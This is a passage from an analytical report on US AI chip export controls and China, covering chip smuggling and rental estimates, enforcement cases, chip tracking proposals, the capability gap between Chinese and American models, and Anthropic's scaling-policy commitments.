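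This is strong evidence that the United States cannot keep China dependent simply by offering it chips. It is weaker evidence that the controls had no influence on Beijing, because Chinese leaders had watched Washington cut off the H20 overnight and reverse the decision three months later, which gave them good reason to avoid relying on the H200. They might have welcomed the H200 if the United States had never restricted chips. That can't be tested, but the 2017 plan suggests that Beijing would have supported Chinese chipmakers anyway.

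American policy since July has given Chinese buyers little reason to feel more secure. The November rule restricted the chips they rent abroad, and Congress is considering a ban on Blackwell sales. Trump, meanwhile, has suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

Chinese companies still buy from Nvidia when they can. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the rules, at a list price of over $35 billion. If the card needs no licence, its TPP must be below 4,800, or about 30 percent of an H100's. Three million cards would then amount to at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents, roughly Huawei's output for 2026. But as the H200 shows, many ordered chips may never reach a Chinese data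 centre.

### The cost to American chip companies

Nvidia has lost business in China. Huang warned in 2025 that the restriction on the H20 alone would cost it $5.5 billion. The November rule on rented chips could cost more, because many of the foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies are also Nvidia's customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would be 10 to 14 percent of Nvidia's current annualised data-centre revenue.

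Critics add that lost sales leave American companies with less to spend on research and could eventually end the US lead in chips. That would seriously weaken the safety argument, which depends on that lead lasting. But the critics' claim does not fit Nvidia's recent results. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the total. In the same quarter, Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on all operating expenses, including research, and returned about three times that, $28.1 billion, to shareholders through dividends and share purchases. It therefore has enough money for research without China.

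Nvidia also can't make enough chips for its other customers. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no data-centre compute sales to China. Kress said the November rule would not reduce total revenue because many other buyers are waiting. She had an interest in reassuring investors, but her statement is hard to reconcile with the company's warnings to officials about the harm from lost sales. While demand exceeds supply, a chip that China doesn't buy usually goes to another customer.

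The argument about research would be stronger if worldwide demand for AI chips fell, because Nvidia would then have spare chips and be shut out of a large market where it could sell them. The argument may also apply better to American makers of chipmaking equipment, because China is building many new chip factories and its spending on machines is harder to replace.

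## How do Chinese developers get restricted computing power?

Chinese developers use many American chips that the United States has never allowed Chinese companies to buy. Smugglers bring some of them into China. Others stay in data centres outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rent them. US export rules generally permitted these rentals until November 2026.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the compute that Chinese companies could use from every source before the November rule. The percentages below come from its median figures.

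| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chips designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 100% |

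By this count, renting and smuggling provide about half of China's compute. A companion article instead estimated how much compute China's models need for training and daily use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. But ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because the figures for rented and smuggled chips are so uncertain.

### Estimating the smuggled chips

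Smugglers do not report their sales, so researchers have to rely on the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways, from chips leaving legal supply chains outside China and from chips for sale inside China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages.

The first estimate starts from a list of cases in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89 percent of that computing power. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then allows for undetected smuggling:

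total smuggled = chips that arrived in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light.

Epoch AI's central assumption is that 25 percent of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. If the known cases involved a hypothetical 130,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.3 million at 10 percent and about 160,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), which are loose comparisons at best.

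The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so dealers look for customers fairly openly and journalists can find them. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and that a typical dealer sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers.

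The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both methods use several of the same cases as evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent counts.

Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at about a third of China's compute, while ChinaTalk's figures imply 16 percent. The main reason is that Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of the total. Putting its smuggling estimate together with ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Chinese chips gives

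660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 460,000 + 904,000) ≈ 33 percent.

Earlier estimates of smuggling were lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. It estimated that about 20,000 to 800,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk started from that median and added 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. Epoch AI's two-year total is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, partly because Epoch counts more chips and partly because it assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s.

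These estimates are also not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer method from CNAS. A single new case can change them considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until news of the Supermicro case raised it to 312,000.

Trade statistics may also be evidence of smuggling. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. However, two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling, and not every server contains restricted chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

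Very little of this trade appears in individual public records. The investigative non-profit C4ADS (2026) searched shipping data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or less than 1 percent of the Malaysian discrepancy.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, the US Justice Department has indicted several of its employees and arrested an executive. Prosecutors allege that the employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary, which sent most of the servers it ordered to China. In the indictment, prosecutors trace $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. These are only accusations, and Epoch AI allows for anything from half to all of the $2.5 billion having been diverted in its model.

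The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is less direct. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors for $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The discrepancy does not show where the other roughly 50,000 went.

Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business", that there is no evidence of illicit transfers and that it has cooperated with BIS inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). Singapore's authorities investigated whether someone had made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and possibly elsewhere, but found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed a crime. The US Justice Department's criminal investigation of the company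 continues.

In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that restricted Blackwell chips were in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Its reporters found the serial number of a 72-chip rack in loan documents, where the owner had offered the rack as collateral, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte, the rack's Taiwanese manufacturer, then traced it to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025, but said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai.

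Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* adds that Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent chips there. One rack is also weak evidence about volume, because its 72 chips equal only about 180 H100s. Reuters found records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI equipment to raise money. Much of it was listed at the same site, but the records do not establish how much of the equipment was restricted.

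Nvidia denied for years that customers were diverting its restricted chips to China, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed that position in testimony to Congress in December. Accounts differ on what he conceded in a closed session on 1 December. Ng's *Five takeaways from Jensen Huang's 11-hour questioning in Washington* quotes a congressman who said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), the same congressman says Huang conceded only that American chips had. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that at a public hearing two days later, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China.

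Huang maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. He also denied that Megaspeed had diverted any, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. If Congress obtains them, they may clarify what the company knew.

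### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia that they could not buy, because BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export.

Renting also has practical advantages over smuggling. A customer can use the newest chips in a large, professionally run cluster, while Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, as ChinaTalk points out. According to a Wall Street Journal report described in Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home.

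ChinaTalk reached its figure of about a million H100-equivalents by starting with known projects, including a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and scaling up to allow for unreported ones. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate. It expects remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The bottom of ChinaTalk's range would also put the share at about a quarter, so the two estimates are compatible.

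It is less clear how much rented compute helps China train its best models. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can use it for large training runs, because data takes time to travel long distances. This delay would be a serious problem for a run split between distant sites, but a run inside one large data centre does not need a fast connection to China. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad could be a bigger obstacle.

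Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If DePue is right, American chips still matter a great deal to China's leading developers. But he made the claim in a social media post, and even if it is true, it doesn't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them.

A data centre can end a rental contract, but the United States has almost no way to recover a chip once it is in China. Rented chips are therefore a less lasting problem for the controls, provided BIS can find out who is using them.

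### BIS and its partners abroad

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly enforcement can work. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's sites. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

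Megaspeed still had other suppliers after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Shipping records show that its Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a unit of Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. An earlier Entity List designation would have restricted sales by these suppliers too.

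More investigators might have shortened the delay, but a lack of staff probably doesn't fully explain it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had acted too late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, a larger budget for BIS would not have helped.

BIS also depends on other governments, because it cannot raid a warehouse in Singapore or Malaysia on its own. Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips since 2025. In October 2026 its customs officers seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million at the country's main airport, after seizing 72 there in June, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). But The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through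 Malaysia* (2026) reports that the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop companies from physically re-exporting chips. Malaysia therefore seems unable to prosecute some cases, even with the permit requirement.

### Customer checks and chip tracking

ChinaTalk wants the government to require cloud companies to identify their customers and report the Chinese ones, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. Even if BIS blocked no customers, the reports would remove much of the guesswork from estimates of rented compute. The objections are that reporting exposes confidential business information and could make cloud companies liable for what their customers do. ChinaTalk accepts that lawyers would need to find ways to limit both problems.

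Customer checks work less well against smuggling because a dishonest buyer can lie. Gigabyte says it had the necessary export permits for the rack that reached Shanghai, along with a written promise from the customer not to divert it. The promise gives Gigabyte grounds to stop supplying the customer, but it did not keep the chips out of China.

Location verification would let a seller or government check where a chip is after the sale. One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that no other device can produce. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

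10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that responded to a Singapore server this quickly could not be in Shanghai. A slow response is harder to interpret because network congestion also causes delays. A disconnected chip does not respond, which might justify an inspection but does not show where the chip is.

Location checks would not prevent rental, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. They would also be of little use for chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to cooperate. Critics also worry that attackers might exploit any function that makes a chip report to an outside server. Foreign buyers may fear that the United States could later use the same channel to collect data or disable their chips, and Chinese regulators have already alleged that Nvidia's H20 has security flaws.

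The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement. As first introduced in 2025, the bill would have required restricted chips to have location verification before export, and required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The version Congress is considering with the defence bill may differ. The Act's value will depend on the technical standard the Commerce Department sets and on whether BIS has enough staff to investigate alerts. A requirement for new exports would not cover chips already sold.

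Nvidia is developing a tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang presented to the Senate as a way to detect and prevent diversion. The company can probably build such a system faster than a regulator can write a standard for one. But the system would catch few smugglers if customers could decline to use it, and Nvidia earns money from the sales that a strict system would stop. Independent inspectors would need access to the results to know how well it worked.

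Some useful checks need no new technology. Bloomberg identified the Shanghai rack by entering its serial number into a public warranty database. Manufacturers could compare such findings with their sales and warranty records, although this would reveal diversion only after it happened.

### What the November rule may change

The November rule targets both rental and smuggling. If it ended all foreign rentals and nothing replaced them, ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute would fall from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to about 1.8 million. The actual fall will probably be smaller, because BIS can license some rentals and the rule exempts small ones.

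The rule has already had some effect on supply. The Rakyat Post reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Malaysia has directed local data-centre operators that use advanced chips to follow the rule. The pause should make diversion harder, but it also delays orders for customers who have no connection to China.

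Chinese developers could instead rent chips inside the United States, which the rule does not prevent, or use more Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Singh. Smuggling could also grow. Epoch AI attributes part of the 2025 increase in smuggling to tighter controls, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July that year, when Washington had halted H20 sales.

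Epoch AI's smuggling estimate ends in 2025, before the H200 approvals, the latest seizures and the new rule, so there is no comparable figure for 2026 yet. BIS's licensing decisions on existing data centres will show whether it intends to end the rental business or mainly supervise it.

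## Have the controls kept Chinese models behind?

The best Chinese models still trail the best American ones, by about four to eight months in most tests that measure the gap in months. The chip controls probably cause part of that gap, but nobody has measured how much. Chinese developers also have less money than American ones, and they keep the gap small by learning from American work.

### The gap in months

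On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, for models up to December 2025. This lag is the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model reaching the same score.

The pace of progress on the index offers a rough check. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI gives 154.0 points to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and 145.3 to Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models of that year. The difference is worth

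8.7 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7.5 months.

Individual scores are uncertain, though. Epoch AI puts Qwen3-Max between 139.8 and 153.2, a gap equal to nearly a year of progress at the frontier.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found in its own comparisons in 2025 that DeepSeek was behind the best American models. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release that November, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI is not a neutral judge, because its job includes advancing American leadership in AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

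The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

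AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Barry's later comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did not narrow the gap further.

| Source | What it compares | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | General | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
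| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Open-weight and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between open-weight and closed models is currently similar to the gap between China and the United States, but only because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Alibaba already offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service, and Tom's Hardware reports that it has done the same with Qwen 4. Comparing open with closed models would make China look further behind than it is if its best model were closed, and closer than it is if an American company published the best open-weight model.

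Epoch AI also reports that the four-month lag it found corresponded to an average gap of 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. Just after a big American release, a Chinese model may be many points behind a rival that is only a few weeks old.

Tom's Hardware projects that the gap could grow to nine months, but this projection is fairly loose. It is based partly on the comparison of GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which Tom's Hardware presents as showing a gap in general intelligence, although the test covered only hacking.

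### Why some rankings show almost no gap

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) a day later. Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). It ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index that month, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By mid-September it was ninth, because American companies had released newer models. A Chinese model will look unusually close to American ones if it comes out shortly before the next round of American releases.

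The results also depend on the choice of tests. Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks on which it published results for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage of a score. Stanford HAI wrote that the distance between the two countries' top models had "closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) gives Stanford's figure for March 2026 as 2.7 percent. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a similar result from Bloomberg Intelligence in October. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, 3 percent below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. That gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year. But on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was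 28 percent below Claude Fable 5.2.

Newer American models and a change of method explain some of that difference, but the percentage-point gap between two models also shrinks as a test becomes easy. Suppose one model solves 90 percent of a test's tasks and another solves 95 percent. Their odds of success are 9 to 1 and 19 to 1, so the second model's odds are about 2.1 times as good. On a harder test where the first model solves 50 percent, the same ratio would put the second at 68 percent. The same difference in ability would then appear as a gap of 18 percentage points instead of 5.

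CAISI avoids much of this problem by scoring models on a scale of odds. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one fixed set of benchmarks to track the gap over several years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. The 3 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that China has caught up.

### The government tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published their results a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests of hacking ability.

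The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw, tries to turn it into a working attack, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

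The second test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, starts with the attacker already inside the network, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven out of ten.

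These results are preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based Kimi K3's overall score on ExploitBench alone. The model succeeded in one of only ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

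The practical gap for an attacker may be smaller than the gap in scores. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the remaining gap "real but narrowing". The comparison with GLM-5.2 shows that Chinese models are improving quickly, but it does not show whether the gap is narrowing, because the American models were improving too.

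### From a compute shortfall to a delay

If compute alone determined how good a model is, a follower with fewer chips would reach each level of capability later, once its own compute had grown enough. Suppose the leader has *r* times as much compute as the follower, and both countries' compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when

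*g*^*t* = *r*, so *t* = ln(*r*) ÷ ln(*g*).

With a tenfold shortfall and fivefold yearly growth, the delay is ln(10) ÷ ln(5) = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

Methods improve too, so a developer that waits needs less compute for the same result. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, "effective compute", which combines chips and methods, grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 each year, and the delay from a tenfold shortfall drops to about 10 months. The table also applies the formula to the sevenfold and sixteenfold estimates of the American advantage in compute.

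| Shortfall | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay if methods also improve threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 14 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 16 times | 21 months | 12 months |

These growth rates are illustrative. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 (March 2023) took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and training xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took 5.0 × 10²⁶, though it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. These estimates imply about fourfold growth a year. Slower growth makes the delay longer, because the follower needs more time to make up the same shortfall.

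The formula covers the whole shortfall in compute, but the controls caused only some of it. Chinese companies spend much less on AI than American ones and would probably have had fewer chips anyway. Suppose that China would have had a quarter of American compute without the controls and has a tenth with them. The controls then account for a factor of 2.5, and at fifteenfold growth their share of the delay is

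ln(2.5) ÷ ln(15) × 12 ≈ 4 months.

The other 6 months would have existed without the controls. The factor of four is a guess, and no historical comparison can replace it because Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, after the first broad controls took effect.

### Why the gap is smaller than the formula predicts

Even after accounting for improving methods, every delay in the table is longer than the observed average of seven months. At fifteenfold growth a year, a seven-month delay corresponds to only about a fivefold shortfall.

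A comparison of two models gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, nearly 16 times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. The formula predicts a lag of about 12 months for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 5 points lower, which is equivalent to about four more months, so its actual lag was about seven months.

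Borrowed methods probably explain much of the difference. In the formula, both countries improve their methods at the same rate, but a follower can also skip the leader's failed experiments. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work, which is close to the delay for a sixteenfold shortfall. Qian adds that Chinese and American developers largely train on the same, mostly Western, internet, so neither has much of an advantage in raw data.

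Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is a more contested way to learn from the leader. The Korea Times reports that in September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it aggressively. The Decoder suggests distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on ExploitBench. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse many tasks of this kind, which leaves fewer examples to learn from.

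A count of the chips inside China leaves out the chips rented abroad. By ChinaTalk's figures, ending all foreign rentals would cut China's compute by more than a third. At fifteenfold growth, that would lengthen the delay by about two months, although the effect would appear only as new models came out. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Z.ai has already postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

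Some tests also make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like a model five months older on AISI's short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when it was new. When Artificial Analysis added new benchmarks in the autumn, including one that measures how often a model invents facts, Chinese models fell slightly further behind. If the real gap on long and unfamiliar tasks is nine or ten months, the formula leaves much less unexplained.

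### What DeepSeek's models show

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that got around the controls with clever engineering. Epoch AI estimates that its R1 model of January 2025 used a fifth as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2023, yet R1 scored 14 points higher. Grok 3, which xAI released a month later, used nearly 90 times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly lower. Sceptics argue that withholding chips is pointless if a Chinese developer can do this with so few. The Business Times reports that DeepSeek's latest gains have renewed this doubt.

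R1 is a poor test of the controls, however, because in early 2025 DeepSeek could still use H800s that Chinese companies had been free to buy until October 2023.

More generally, efficient methods help any developer who has them. Suppose DeepSeek found a way to get the same results with a third of the compute. If it kept the method secret, a tenfold shortfall in compute would shrink to an effective 3.3 times, and the delay would fall from 10 months to about 5. Once DeepSeek published the method, American developers could use it on ten times as many chips, and the delay would return to 10 months. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so efficiency gives them a lasting advantage only if they keep finding improvements faster than the Americans do.

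DeepSeek's later results suggest that it has fallen further behind since January 2025, when R1 scored about 3 points less than OpenAI's o1, then the best American model. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 9 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, a gap of about eight months at the usual pace of progress. CAISI also found an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The 3 percent gap on LiveBench in October is the best recent evidence for the sceptics, but it comes from one benchmark, on which only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

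DeepSeek has also behaved as if it were short of chips. For instance, it tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips. Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory is the main limit on Chinese AI and leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. Estimates of what it took to train R1 leave out such experiments, so they understate the compute a developer needs to keep making discoveries. Money and staff also limit DeepSeek, which had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

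DeepSeek's models are good evidence that a skilled developer can follow the frontier closely despite a chip shortage, but not that the shortage has no effect.

### Running models with fewer chips

In the formula, a tenfold shortage of chips delays the training of a new model by 10 to 17 months. But even with the same model as its rival, a country with a tenth of the compute can run only a tenth as many copies at once. Learning from the rival's methods doesn't close that gap if the rival uses them too.

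Training also increasingly requires running the model many times. After the initial training, developers have the model attempt many tasks and reward the successful attempts. Qian cites an estimate that this later stage will take 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024. A country that cannot run many copies of a model will therefore also find it harder to train the next one.

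The low prices of Chinese models suggest that their developers may not be short of chips. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But The Business Times describes a "brutal price war" in China, so low prices may reflect thin profits and efficient models as much as plentiful compute.

Publishing a model's weights also lets other companies supply the chips to run it. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. When an American customer uses Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 through a company like Fireworks, an American company supplies the computing power for a Chinese model.

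Chinese officials seem to consider training models a harder problem than running them, since they reportedly wanted companies to save their H200s for training. That may be because Huawei's chips and software are less of a handicap in running models, even if China has too few of the chips.

The number of copies of a model that can be run matters much more for some catastrophic risks than for others. Automating AI research on a large scale or running a national surveillance system takes a huge number of chips, so a shortage limits both even after China has a capable model. A criminal who downloads published weights needs very few chips, and at DeepSeek's price, a thousand attempts at AISI's simulated attack would cost about $1,200. The controls therefore protect against this kind of misuse mainly by delaying the model's release.

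## Do American developers and the US government use their lead for safety?

The safety argument depends on the leading country using part of its lead to be more cautious. American developers may well be more careful than Chinese ones, but that alone would not show that a larger lead makes them more careful. The safety policy of Amodei's company, Anthropic, comes closest to a written promise to use a lead for caution.

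### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original 2023 version committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, whatever other developers did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company dropped this commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The new policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The table summarises those in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July. The table's last row is a case for which the appendix makes no promise.

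| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
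| A competitor is close and lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay |

Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover.

A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that helps to double the pace of AI progress, so that two years' normal progress happens in one. If better chips and methods together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic specified that a model does not meet this second test if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep the overall pace constant. The promises could therefore remain inactive while AI does a growing share of the research.

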